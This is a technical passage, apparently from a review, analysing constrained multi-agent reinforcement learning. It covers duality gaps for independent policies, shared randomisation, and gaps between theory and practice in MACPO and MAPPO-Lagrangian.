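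They also derived a guarantee for primal-dual training in general. After $T$ multiplier updates, the bound on lost reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound on violations, weighted by the largest value allowed for each multiplier, shrinks toward twice the duality gap at the same rate, so more training may not bring the policy within its limits. The violation bound counts each saved policy separately, so a policy within the limits cannot offset one that exceeds them.

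Alatur and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in constrained Markov potential games, where a single function measures what each agent gains when it alone changes its policy. Chen and colleagues note that this result also applies to cooperative teams whose agents all receive the same reward.

Kahe and Kebriaei accept that a gap may exist and solve the dual problem anyway. Their convergence proof assumes that training leads to exactly one policy at each setting of the multipliers, and that this policy changes continuously with them. The two-agent game violates the first assumption, because at any positive $\lambda$, "both always 0" and "both always 1" are stable outcomes of individual learning, and the starting point determines which one the team reaches.

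### Training without a multiplier

Chen and colleagues propose a primal algorithm, which works on the policies directly and has no multipliers. It repeats these steps:

1. It checks the constraints in random order and stops at the first one that the policy violates by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. If it finds one, every agent updates its policy to improve that constraint alone. Otherwise, every agent updates to increase reward.
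3. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $\exp(\alpha Q)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q$ is the expected total after that action, averaged over what its teammates usually do.

On the matching game, with $\alpha = 0.001$, runs of this algorithm from five starting policies all approached the best product policy and met both requirements after about 2,500 updates. The proof covers only starting points in a region where the two agents' probabilities are already fairly similar.

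The algorithm would also solve the two-agent game. With small steps, both the reward updates and the cost updates bring $p$ and $q$ closer together. Alternating between them then keeps both probabilities near 0.293, as long as neither starts at exactly 0 or 1.

However, the algorithm can miss benefits that require two agents to change at once, because each agent judges its actions against its teammates' average behaviour. Chen and colleagues measure this with an advantage gap $\zeta$, the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the agents' separate advantages. The guarantee contains a term proportional to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an advantage gap of 0.01 makes this term about 100, which is also the highest possible total discounted reward when each step's reward is at most 1. In the two-agent game, the difference is $(a^1 - p)(a^2 - q)$,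 which can be as large as 1, so the guarantee is of no use there even though the algorithm works.

In a second example by Chen and colleagues, the primal algorithm fails and the primal-dual method succeeds, so neither method is better on every task. The agents earn reward only when both choose 0, and they have to match at least 90% of the time. The primal-dual method finds the optimal policy, always choosing 0, in one iteration. Under the primal algorithm, if one agent starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, the two probabilities still add up to 1 after every update, so the agents never match more than half the time.

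### A conflicting result for partial observation

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion for teams with partial observation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which agents receive observations instead of the full state. Each agent may base its actions on everything it has observed and done so far, along with any observations that all agents receive. At each step, every agent randomizes over its own actions independently, with no common randomness. The strong duality theorem requires finitely many actions, countably many possible observations, bounded constraint costs and an objective that cannot become infinitely good.

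The two-agent game meets these conditions if the agents play it once, observe nothing useful, and then remain forever in a state with no reward or cost. It also meets Slater's condition, since always choosing 0 incurs no cost. The theorem therefore implies that some independent policy earns 0.5 within the limit. But the best such policy earns 0.086, as calculated above, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

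In the proof, each agent randomly draws a whole policy before the start, independently of the others. The proof wrongly treats the set of all such draws as convex. The average of "both always 0" and "both always 1" is the shared coin, which independent draws cannot produce. Averaging each agent's own probabilities stays within the set but gives $p = q = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$, that policy has a Lagrangian of 0, while the two policies it averages each have 0.5.

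A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), repeats the theorem for the same policies and uses it to support a primal-dual training method. It also warns that a policy that optimizes the Lagrangian may break the constraints, even at the optimal multiplier. The same is true for a single agent. If one controller chose both actions in the game, the coin and the two extremes would all be equally good at $\lambda = 1$. Still, the controller could choose the right policy, which independent agents cannot do.

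Later work by the same researchers is consistent with the game. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian (2025) write that when agents randomize independently, the set of occupation measures is generally nonconvex, so strong duality may fail. They prove that the team can achieve nothing more by having each agent independently draw its own policy before the start. Drawing the policies jointly does make the set convex.

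### Adding a shared signal

A team can randomize jointly by using one random number before each run to choose which saved set of policies all the agents load. The agents then act independently. One agent can draw the number and send it to the others, or they can all use the same random seed. Khan and Subramanian prove that, with finitely many observations and policies that may use the whole history, a single draw before the start achieves as much as a coordinator who randomizes at every step.

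With one limit, alternating between two saved policies is enough. If one has a cost of 18 per run and the other 6, using the first in a third of runs gives an average cost of 10. The swings during training are useful here because they produce both policies. In the matching game, each extreme fails one requirement, but a team that used each in at least one run out of 16 would meet both requirements and earn the full dual value of 2.

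The agents must switch between whole policies rather than average them. In the two-agent game, averaging the action probabilities of the two extremes gives $p = q = 0.5$, with a reward of 0.25 and a cost of 0.75. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks is even less predictable.

A mixture meets a limit only on average. With the coin, half of all runs have a cost of 1, twice the limit. That may be acceptable for energy use, but not for collisions with people. If every run has to be safe, an engineer should check the cost of every policy the team might load, including the last one from training.

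Sometimes the agents already have a shared signal. In the matching game, a step counter is enough, because both agents can choose 0 at the first step and 1 from then on, which meets both requirements and earns 2. The gap of 3/4 exists only because the policies in that example cannot depend on time. Random variation that every agent observes, such as a load's exact starting position, can also act as a shared coin flip. If both agents in the two-agent game first saw the same random number, they could reach 0.5 with a product policy, even if the number had no effect on reward or cost.

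A proof that gaps can exist does not establish how large the gap is on a given task. For rewards between 0 and 1, the general upper bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total reward. The gap is zero if the policy with the highest reward meets the limit. It is also zero in any one-step game where reward and cost are sums of separate contributions from each agent, because the expected totals then depend only on how often each agent takes each action, not on whether the agents coordinate their actions.

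Computing the gap exactly would require the best policy at every multiplier, which nobody can find for large neural networks. A rough check is to compare the best mixture of saved policies with the best single saved policy, where both must meet the limit. If the mixture gets a much higher reward, a shared signal is probably worth adding. If the rewards are about the same, the gap may be small, or training may have missed better policies of either kind.

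## MACPO: updating agents one at a time under a cost limit

In the two-agent game, training swings between extremes because a multiplier penalises cost but doesn't rule out updates that break the limit. Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) tries to rule them out. The agents update one at a time, each looking for the change to its own policy that most raises the team's reward while staying close to its old policy and within its own cost limit.

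Gu and colleagues introduced MACPO in 2021 for agents with individual costs and published a journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, in 2023. They offer a proof that, under ideal conditions, the team's reward never falls and no agent exceeds its cost limit at any iteration. The practical algorithm makes far larger updates than the proof allows, and one step of the proof fails when agents affect each other's costs.

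To keep the notation short, the derivation below numbers the agents in the order in which they update and gives each agent one cost.

### Splitting an advantage between agents

Taking turns helps only if each agent can tell what its own change adds to the changes already made. Let $Q^{1:h}(s, a^{1:h})$ be the expected total reward if agents 1 to $h$ take the given actions now and the others act as usual. Agent $h$'s advantage, given the actions of the agents before it, is

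$$A^h(s, a^{1:h-1}, a^h) = Q^{1:h}(s, a^{1:h}) - Q^{1:h-1}(s, a^{1:h-1})$$

The advantage decomposition lemma states that these terms add up to the advantage of the joint action:

$$A(s, a) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A^h(s, a^{1:h-1}, a^h)$$

The proof is a telescoping sum. For three agents, the right side is $(Q^1 - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^1) + (Q^{1:3} - Q^{1:2})$. Everything cancels except $Q^{1:3} - V$, which is the advantage of the joint action.

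Suppose again that three interchangeable robots have to shift a load sideways, and that one robot's push is enough. The expected total reward is 50 if all of them act as usual.

| Robots that push sideways | Expected total reward | Advantage of the robot just added |
|---|---|---|
| None chosen yet | 50 | – |
| Robot 1 | 56 | +6 |
| Robots 1 and 2 | 53 | −3 |
| All three | 41 | −12 |

The advantages add up to −9, which is the true effect of all three robots pushing. If each robot evaluated its push assuming its teammates behaved as usual, each would expect a gain of 6, and all three would push. When the robots update in sequence, robot 2 takes into account that robot 1 already pushes and finds that a second push would do harm.

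The lemma holds for any reward, whereas older methods such as VDN and QMIX assume that the team's value has a particular form, for example a sum of one value per agent. The lemma also holds for any order of agents, but the individual terms depend on the order. If robot 3 came first, its advantage would be +6 instead of −12, so the terms from a single ordering do not measure how much credit or blame each robot deserves.

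### Raising the reward one agent at a time

When agent $h$'s turn comes, the agents before it already have new policies. It scores a candidate policy by its average advantage:

$$L^h = \mathbb{E}\big[A^h(s, a^{1:h-1}, a^h)\big]$$

Here the states come from runs of the old policies, the actions $a^{1:h-1}$ from the new policies of the earlier agents, and $a^h$ from agent $h$'s candidate policy. This score is called a surrogate because it stands in for the true change in reward, which nobody can measure before running the new policies. If agent $h$ keeps its old policy, $L^h$ is zero, because the advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from that policy.

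The trust region bound of Schulman and colleagues turns these scores into a guarantee. Applied to the whole team, it gives

$$J_R(\bar\pi) \ge J_R(\pi) + \sum_{h=1}^{n} \big(L^h - \kappa D^h\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{4\gamma \max |A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the new joint policy and $D^h$ is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent $h$'s old and new policies. The lemma splits the team's advantage into the terms $L^h$. The KL divergence splits as well, because the logarithm of a product policy is a sum with one term per agent.

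Each agent maximizes its own bracket, $L^h - \kappa D^h$. Leaving its policy unchanged gives zero, so the maximum is never negative. The sum of these maxima is therefore nonnegative, and the team's reward cannot fall. Kuba and colleagues used this argument in HATRPO, an earlier sequential method without cost limits, and Gu and colleagues added the costs.

### Protecting every agent's limit

For costs, Gu and colleagues state this bound for each agent $i$:

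$$J_C^i(\bar\pi) \le J_C^i(\pi) + L_C^i + \kappa_C^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^h$$

$L_C^i$ is agent $i$'s average cost advantage under its own new policy, with teammates acting as before. The coefficient $\kappa_C^i$ has the same form as $\kappa$ but uses agent $i$'s largest cost advantage instead of the largest reward advantage. Teammates' new policies appear only in the distances $D^h$, so if every agent's policy changes only slightly, agent $i$ can control its cost by considering only its own policy.

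An agent therefore has to respect two restrictions on its turn. The bound on its own cost must stay within its own limit. It must also leave enough room for everyone else, because its movement adds $\kappa_C^i D^h$ to the bound of every teammate $i$. Call the amount by which a teammate's bound is still below its limit that teammate's margin. Agent $h$'s KL radius, the furthest it may move, is then

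$$\delta^h = \min_{i \ne h} \frac{\text{margin of agent } i}{\kappa_C^i}$$

In the following example, all three limits are 6, the current costs are 4, 5 and 3, and every coefficient is 100, which is unrealistically small.

| Turn | KL radius | KL used | Change in own cost, $L_C$ | Margins afterwards (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 |
| Agent 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | +1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 2.6 |
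| Agent 2 | 0.006 | 0.003 | +0.3 | 0.3, 0, 2.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3, 0, 2.3 |

Agent 1's update reduces every agent's margin by 0.4, and the increase in its own cost reduces its own margin by another 1.0. Agent 2 then uses up the rest of its own margin, so agent 3 cannot update at all, even though agent 3 is far below its own limit. True costs are usually lower than the bound, so measuring them again at the next iteration restores some margin.

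Combining the two bounds gives the theorem. If the team starts within all its limits and follows this procedure exactly, then $J_R(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J_R(\pi_k)$ and $J_C^i(\pi_k) \le c^i$ for every agent $i$ at every iteration $k$.

The theorem does not guarantee that the team's reward will improve. If the true costs of two agents are exactly at their limits, each one sets the other's radius to zero. No agent can then update its policy again, so the reward stays the same. If all agents received the same cost and had the same limit, they would reach that limit together, and their steps would shrink towards zero as they approached it.

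### The practical algorithm

Nobody can check the KL divergence in every state a robot might visit, so MACPO approximates the procedure. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The team runs its current policies. One centralized critic provides the reward advantages, and a separate cost critic for each agent provides that agent's cost advantages.
2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents.
3. The agent whose turn it is estimates how its policy parameters affect reward, its own cost and the average KL divergence.
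4. It solves a small optimization problem for the best step.
5. A line search tries the full step, then shorter and shorter ones, until the data show a better reward score and a cost within the limit.
6. If no step can satisfy the cost limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers cost.
7. The algorithm reweights the reward advantages to account for the agent's new policy, and the next agent starts at step 3.

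After the last agent, the critics train on the same data.

Reweighting lets all the agents share one batch of runs. Suppose robot 1 used to push sideways half the time and now does so 60% of the time. For robot 2's update, the runs in which robot 1 pushed sideways get a weight of $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and the others get $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The weighted data then resemble runs with robot 1's new policy. Because the agents choose their actions independently, the weights from successive updates multiply, which makes the estimates noisier for agents later in the order. Randomizing the order spreads this noise across the agents.

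For the small optimization problem, let $x$ be the change in the agent's parameters. The algorithm treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy and the KL divergence as a quadratic:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top x \le m, \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $m$ is the agent's slack, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The solution has the form

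$$x = \frac{1}{\mu} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{r - \mu m}{u}\Big)$$

with $r = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $u = b^\top H^{-1} b$. The multiplier $\lambda$ weights the cost as before, while $\mu$ scales the step to fit the trust region. With $q = g^\top H^{-1} g$, its value is $\sqrt{q/2\delta}$ if the cost limit does not matter for this step, and otherwise

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/u}{2\delta - m^2/u}}$$

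An example with a two-parameter agent shows how the slack determines the step. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step has length at most 1. The reward gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the cost gradient is $(0, 1)$, so only the second parameter affects cost.

| Slack $m$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Step $x$ | Predicted reward change | Predicted cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | +5.0 | +0.8 |
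| 0.6 | 1.75 | (0.8, 0.6) | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 4 | (1, 0) | +3.0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 6.25 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.6 |
| −1.2 | none (recovery) | (0, −1) | −4.0 | −1.0 |

With plenty of slack, the agent follows the reward gradient. At the limit, it changes only the parameter that leaves cost alone. When it is 0.6 over, it can still return to the limit in one step without losing reward. When it is 1.2 over, no step of length 1 is enough, so the recovery step gives up on reward and uses the whole trust region to lower cost:

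$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

A line search can shorten this step too. The formula covers agents with one cost constraint. Gu and colleagues give no equivalent for agents with several constraints, where lowering one cost might raise another.

Zheng and colleagues point out that MACPO solves for its multipliers again at every actor's update. The multipliers depend only on the current slack, so $\lambda$ drops to zero as soon as there is enough slack, whereas a primal-dual multiplier falls gradually after a long violation.

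This also removes the swings in the two-agent game. Suppose both agents start by choosing 1 with probability 0.1, and each checks the team's true cost on its turn. With small steps, both probabilities rise together to about 0.293, the best independent policy. With large steps, agent 1 can use all the slack under the cost limit in one update, raising its probability to 0.444 while agent 2's stays at 0.1. The team then earns 0.044 instead of 0.086 and is stuck, because neither agent can raise the reward alone without breaking the limit.

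### How far practice departs from the theorem

The practical algorithm drops most of what the theorem relies on. It limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, and it gives every agent the same fixed threshold instead of a radius based on teammates' margins. It also omits the terms with $\kappa$ from the reward objective and the cost limit. Each agent checks a linear prediction of its own cost, and only the small threshold limits how much its update can affect its teammates' costs.

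The KL threshold is too large for the bound to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is 39,600, the same as for a single agent. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0065 on their simulated MuJoCo robots, so each agent's update can add about 257 to the bound on every agent's cost. The cost limits on the main tasks were between 0.2 and 5. No policy's total cost can exceed 100 in these tasks, so the bound excludes no policy.

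If the team instead followed the theorem with a slack of 0.2, all the agents together could use a KL divergence of only 0.000005 per iteration. For a choice between two equally likely actions, that would allow the probability of one action to rise from 50% to about 50.16%, whereas the threshold of 0.0065 lets each agent raise it to about 55.7%.

This conclusion holds even with a tighter inequality. In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) halve the coefficient, which still leaves about 129 per agent. They also bound how far cost can exceed the limit if every agent checks only its own predicted cost, as in the practical algorithm. The bound is the coefficient times the sum of all the agents' KL thresholds, so it grows with the size of the team.

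The theorem also requires the initial policies to be safe. If any agent is over its cost limit, its margin is negative, and so is the radius it sets for its teammates. No update can satisfy a negative radius, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Gu and colleagues nevertheless allow unsafe initial policies in their pseudocode and refer to the experiments for support. In those experiments, MACPO reduced costs from unsafe starting points, which is evidence for the recovery step but does not follow from the theorem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes the condition explicit by starting its proof sketch from a feasible policy.

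Finally, the theorem assumes exact advantages, but a critic trained on a few thousand steps can only estimate them. Zheng and colleagues list sampling error, local approximations and line searches that stop after a few tries as reasons why practical updates carry no guarantee for individual runs.

### When teammates affect an agent's cost

The cost bound has a more basic problem, which smaller steps and better critics would not solve. Its proof starts from the trust region bound for the whole team, which uses the cost advantage of the joint action, $A_C^i(s, a)$. Gu and colleagues replace this with $A_C^i(s, a^i)$, the advantage of agent $i$'s own action averaged over its teammates' old policies. The two are equal if teammates' actions do not affect agent $i$'s present or future cost. Otherwise, the bound leaves out the effect of the teammates' new policies.

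In the formal model, teammates cannot change an agent's immediate cost, but they can affect its later costs through the next state. In a version of the junction example, car 2 crosses on red with probability 0.5. If it does, the disrupted traffic gives car 1 a cost of 1 at the next step, whatever car 1 does, and the run ends there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, car 1's expected cost is 0.495, just within a limit of 0.5.

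Now car 2 raises its probability of crossing to 0.6, and car 1's expected cost rises to 0.594, even though the bound on this increase is zero. Car 1 has not changed its policy, so $L_C^1 = 0$. Its own actions never affect its cost, so its largest own-action cost advantage is zero, and so is $\kappa_C^1$. Car 1's margin therefore places no restriction on how much car 2 can change its policy.

Zhao and colleagues repeat this step in their proof, arguing that teammates' actions do not change the quantity being averaged. That is true of the own-action advantage, but the bound they start from requires the joint advantage.

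The bound does hold when each agent has a separate state that only its own actions change. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a model, in which only a common reward connects the agents. Battery limits on robots that work in separate rooms would fit this model.

The MuJoCo tasks do not, since the agents move joints of the same body. On the Ant robots, every agent receives a cost of 1 when the torso is less than 1.8 m from a wall or the robot topples over. The environment measures the torso after all the joints have moved, so even the immediate cost depends on all the agents' actions. Assigning the cost one step later, as a property of the new state, would satisfy the formal definition, but the proof would still fail because all the agents determine that state together, as in the junction example.

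The decomposition lemma offers a fix because it applies to cost as well as reward, as it does in Lei and colleagues' method for two robots. With individual costs, each agent would have to predict its effect on every agent's cost, which takes $n^2$ predictions for $n$ agents. With a shared cost, each agent makes only one prediction.

The published pseudocode does not do this. It reweights the reward advantages after each agent's update but leaves the cost advantages and the measured slack unchanged. If the agents share a cost, each one can therefore use the same slack again, as far as its trust region allows. Zheng and colleagues describe a shared-cost form of MACPO in which the cost estimates also account for earlier agents' updates, which makes it the better choice for a shared limit.

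### What the method costs to compute

In practice, the method is a cautious search. The sequential reward updates still let agents account for each other's changes, and the multiplier still responds immediately to the current slack. The theorem does not guarantee the costs of the resulting policies, so an engineer has to measure them.

The main computational burden is the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. For a network with 10,000 parameters, $H$ would have 100 million entries. MACPO avoids inverting $H$ directly by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds $H^{-1}g$ through repeated multiplications but adds a further approximation. According to Zhao and colleagues, MACPO's updates are often infeasible, and the recovery steps that follow sometimes undo earlier progress and waste samples.

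Zhao and colleagues measured the training speed and memory use of MACPO and their own method, MAFOCOPS, on the same graphics processor. MAFOCOPS also updates agents in sequence but needs no second derivatives. The Ant robot always has eight joints, divided equally among the agents.

| Agents | MACPO, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, steps per second | MACPO memory | MAFOCOPS memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
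| 2 | 218 | 270 | 23.6 MiB | 21.8 MiB |
| 4 | 130 | 160 | 31.2 MiB | 24.2 MiB |
| 8 | 73 | 115 | 66.3 MiB | 57.0 MiB |

At these speeds, 10 million steps of training with MACPO take about 13 hours with two agents and 38 hours with eight. Memory use is small for modern hardware, so time is the practical constraint. Going from two agents to eight makes MACPO three times slower, but MAFOCOPS, which does not use second derivatives, also slows down by a factor of 2.3. Much of the slowdown therefore comes with updating more agents in turn.

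## MAPPO-Lagrangian: replacing the hard limit with a learned penalty

MACPO's constrained step is slow to compute and awkward to implement. MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced alongside MACPO, keeps the sequential updates and individual cost limits but trains each agent with ordinary PPO. The method subtracts a cost penalty, scaled by a multiplier, from the reward advantage.

The multiplier is meant to rise until the agent is back within its cost limit, but the published pseudocode, the published settings and the released code treat it differently. The penalty stays close to zero under the pseudocode and close to its starting value in the released code. In both cases, the cost limit has almost no influence on training, so anyone who uses the method has to check how their version updates the multiplier.

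### The objective

In MACPO, each agent maximizes its reward surrogate $L^h$ while keeping its predicted cost within the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi^h}\ \Big[L^h - \lambda\,\big(L_C^h + e\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to an average KL divergence of at most } \delta$$

Here $e = J_C - c$ is the agent's current excess (the negative of its slack), and $L_C^h$ is the predicted change in its cost. Their sum is the predicted excess after the agent's update. An agent with several costs has a separate penalty and multiplier for each.

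PPO clipping then replaces the KL constraint, and one combined advantage replaces the two surrogates:

$$M - \lambda A_C$$

$M$ is the reward advantage, reweighted for the new policies of the agents that have already updated. $A_C$ is the cost advantage of the agent's own action.

In their equations, Gu and colleagues also subtract $\lambda e$ from the combined advantage of every action, but their pseudocode leaves this term out. The term makes no difference with exact averages, because an agent's action probabilities always add up to 1 and the same amount is subtracted for every action. The pseudocode is still the better guide, because the term can harm training in a finite batch. With $\lambda = 0.78$ and an excess of 20, it would lower every combined advantage by 15.6. Almost every action in the batch would then have a negative advantage, and training would make those actions less likely.

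### One iteration, step by step

In the pseudocode, an iteration starts and ends as in MACPO: the team collects one batch of runs, the agents update in random order, and the critics train last. Each agent needs a separate cost critic for every cost, so three robots with two limits each need six, plus the one reward critic they share. On its turn, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It sets all its multipliers to 0.
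2. It subtracts each multiplier times the matching cost advantage from $M$, which for the first agent is simply the reward advantage.
3. It repeats two operations five times. First it takes a gradient step on the clipped objective, then it updates its multipliers.
4. It keeps the resulting policy. The algorithm multiplies $M$, without the cost penalty, by the ratio of the agent's new action probabilities to its old ones, and the next agent starts at step 1.

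For the simulated MuJoCo robots, Gu and colleagues ran 16 simulations in parallel for 1,000 steps each, or 16,000 steps per batch. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, the clipping range to 0.2, the policy learning rate to 0.00009 and the critic learning rate to 0.005. They also list a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.001 for the multiplier. The list of cost limits is labelled for MACPO only, so anyone reproducing MAPPO-Lagrangian has to assume that the same limits apply.

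### A worked update

Suppose robot 1 has already updated and robot 2 is next. The table shows three steps from the batch, with $\lambda = 0.78$. Robot 1's ratio is the probability of the action it took at that step under its new policy, divided by the probability under its old policy.

| Robot 2's action | Reward advantage | Robot 1's ratio | $M$ | Cost advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
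| Push hard | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 | 3.6 − 4.68 = −1.08 |
| Push gently | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.39 = 0.81 |
| Steer away | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −4 | −0.8 + 3.12 = 2.32 |

Trained on reward alone, robot 2 would learn to push hard more often and steer away less often. With the cost penalty, it learns to push hard less often once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6 and to steer away more often once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. The gentle push remains worthwhile because it adds little cost.

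Clipping then limits how much the objective can gain from changing the policy over the five gradient steps. Suppose robot 2 used to push hard with probability 0.5 in that state and steer away with probability 0.2. Lowering the probability of pushing hard below 0.4, or raising the probability of steering away above 0.24, does not improve the objective any further.

If both probabilities end at those bounds, robot 3 receives $3.6 \times 0.8 = 2.88$ for the first step and $-0.8 \times 1.2 = -0.96$ for the third. These values don't include a cost penalty. Robot 3 subtracts its own penalty, which it calculates from its own multiplier and cost advantages.

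### How the multiplier moves

After each gradient step, the pseudocode updates the multiplier like this:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,\Big[(1-\gamma)\,e + \text{average over runs of } \sum_t r_t A_{C,t}\Big]\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the ratio of the agent's new action probability to its old one at step $t$. The first term in the square brackets raises $\lambda$ while the agent is over its limit. The second estimates how the agent's new policy changes its cost. If the first few gradient steps have already made costly actions less likely, this term is negative and slows the rise.

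The two terms are on different scales. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a discounted total into a cost per step, so an excess of 20 contributes 0.2. But the second term sums the cost advantages over the whole run instead of averaging them. In a run of 1,000 steps, an average advantage of −0.0002 per step cancels an excess of 20. A critic that predicts totals of up to 100 will easily make errors of that size, so the sign of the update can depend on noise. Averaging over steps would put both terms on the same scale.

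The pseudocode also estimates the excess in an unusual way, by averaging the cost critic's predictions over all the states in the batch. The formal limit applies instead to the expected discounted cost from the start of a run. Suppose a robot takes 300 steps to reach a wall and then stays too close to it for the other 700, at a cost of 1 per step. Its discounted cost from the start is only about 4.9, because the costs come late, but an accurate critic's predictions average about 70 over the run. With a limit of 20, the robot meets the formal constraint, but the pseudocode gives an excess of about 50.

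For long runs, this estimate is close to the average cost per step divided by $1-\gamma$. In the example, the cost per step is 0.7, and $0.7 / 0.01 = 70$. A limit of 20 therefore works roughly like a limit of 0.2 per step, or 200 over a run of 1,000 steps. An engineer may prefer this to a limit on the discounted total, which hardly counts late collisions, but has to know how the limit works when choosing its value.

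### When teammates influence the cost

An agent's multiplier responds to its total cost, regardless of which agent causes it. On the Ant robots, all the agents receive the same cost, so their excesses are equal apart from critic errors. The first term therefore pushes all their multipliers up together, even if only one agent's joints steer the robot into the wall.

In theory, this does no harm to an agent that has no effect on the cost, because its true cost advantage is zero for every action and stays zero under any multiplier. Estimated advantages contain errors because they come from runs in which all the agents act at once. If robot 1 drives the load into a wall while robot 2 steers correctly, robot 2's action at that step also gets a high cost advantage. These errors average out over enough data, but the multiplier magnifies them. At $\lambda = 5$, an error of 1 in the cost advantage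 can outweigh a reward advantage of 4.

As in MACPO's pseudocode, the cost estimates stay the same from one agent's turn to the next, so several agents can each correct for the same excess cost.

### The multiplier reset

The worked update uses a multiplier of 0.78, far above any value the pseudocode produces. The pseudocode resets each agent's multiplier to 0 at the start of every turn. With a learning rate of 0.001, an excess of 20 and cost advantages that average zero, each update adds $0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$, so $\lambda$ is 0.001 after five updates. The hard push would then have a combined advantage of 3.594, compared with 3.6 without a penalty.

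Taken literally, the pseudocode doesn't apply even this small penalty. It subtracts the cost once, before the five gradient steps, when $\lambda$ is still 0. The updated multiplier never enters the objective, and the pseudocode resets it to 0 at the agent's next turn. The result is HAPPO, the sequential version of PPO, trained on reward alone. For the multiplier to have any effect, an implementer has to repeat the subtraction before every gradient step.

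The settings list 40 minibatches, which suggests another reading of the algorithm, in which the code splits each batch into 40 parts and updates on each part separately. If the multiplier also updates each time, it gets 200 updates per turn and reaches 0.04. The hard push would still have a combined advantage of 3.36.

There is a reason to start from zero: every turn is a new constrained problem with its own best multiplier. MACPO also computes its multipliers from scratch each time, but it solves for them exactly, while MAPPO-Lagrangian takes a few small steps towards them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps can be too few early in training, and suggest taking more. But at 0.0002 per step, the multiplier would need 3,000 steps to reach the 0.6 at which the hard push turns negative. Long before then, the agent would have made the hard push more likely, up to the edge of the clipping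 range.

A persistent multiplier keeps its value from one iteration to the next, so small updates can add up. With the same excess and five updates per iteration, it would reach 0.1 after 100 iterations and 0.6 after 600. This is still slow, since 600 iterations take 9.6 million environment steps, but the penalty keeps growing while the agent is over its limit. The penalty also remains after the excess has gone, which may keep the agent more cautious than necessary for a while. Resetting the multiplier avoids this, but is an advantage only if each turn includes enough updates to find the right value.

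### What the released code and other libraries do

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), which compares a new method called Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian, treats the coefficient of 0.78 as the starting value of $\lambda$. It reports that the official code uses a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for the multiplier, a ten-thousandth of the published figure.

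With this learning rate, it hardly matters whether the code resets the multiplier $\lambda$. A training run of 10 million steps has 625 batches. Even with 200 updates per batch and a constant excess of 20, $\lambda$ would rise only from 0.78 to 0.7825. Raising or lowering the limit by 20 would also change $\lambda$ by no more than about 0.0025, and the limit affects the policy only through $\lambda$.

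So with the released settings, MAPPO-Lagrangian is practically HAPPO with a fixed penalty on cost, and that penalty is again difficult to choose. If Gu and colleagues' results come from these settings, they show that a weight of about 0.78 suits the tested tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether the multiplier could reach a suitable weight on another task.

The two-agent game can go wrong in two ways when $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.78, and the cost limit plays no part in either. An agent gains by choosing 1 more often whenever its teammate chooses 1 with probability above 0.438. If both start above that value, they end up always choosing 1, at twice the allowed cost. If both start below it, they end up always choosing 0 and earn nothing.

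Def-MARL found a similar sensitivity in simulated navigation tasks, using a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian with a different network architecture and starting multipliers of 1 and 5. When the multiplier started at 1, the agents generally did well on the task but often broke the safety constraints. Raising the starting value to 5 made them safer but much worse at the task. In one test, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. The team left one agent behind when the multiplier started at 1 and ignored the goals altogether when it started at 5.

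SafePO, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a general multiplier module that works differently. According to SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, $\lambda$ starts at 0.001 and persists throughout training. The module updates it once per round of training, using the measured cost of whole runs instead of a critic's predictions. The learning rate is 0.035, but the module uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. If the cost stays above the limit by a constant amount, each update therefore adds about 0.035 to $\lambda$, whether that amount is 1 or 20.

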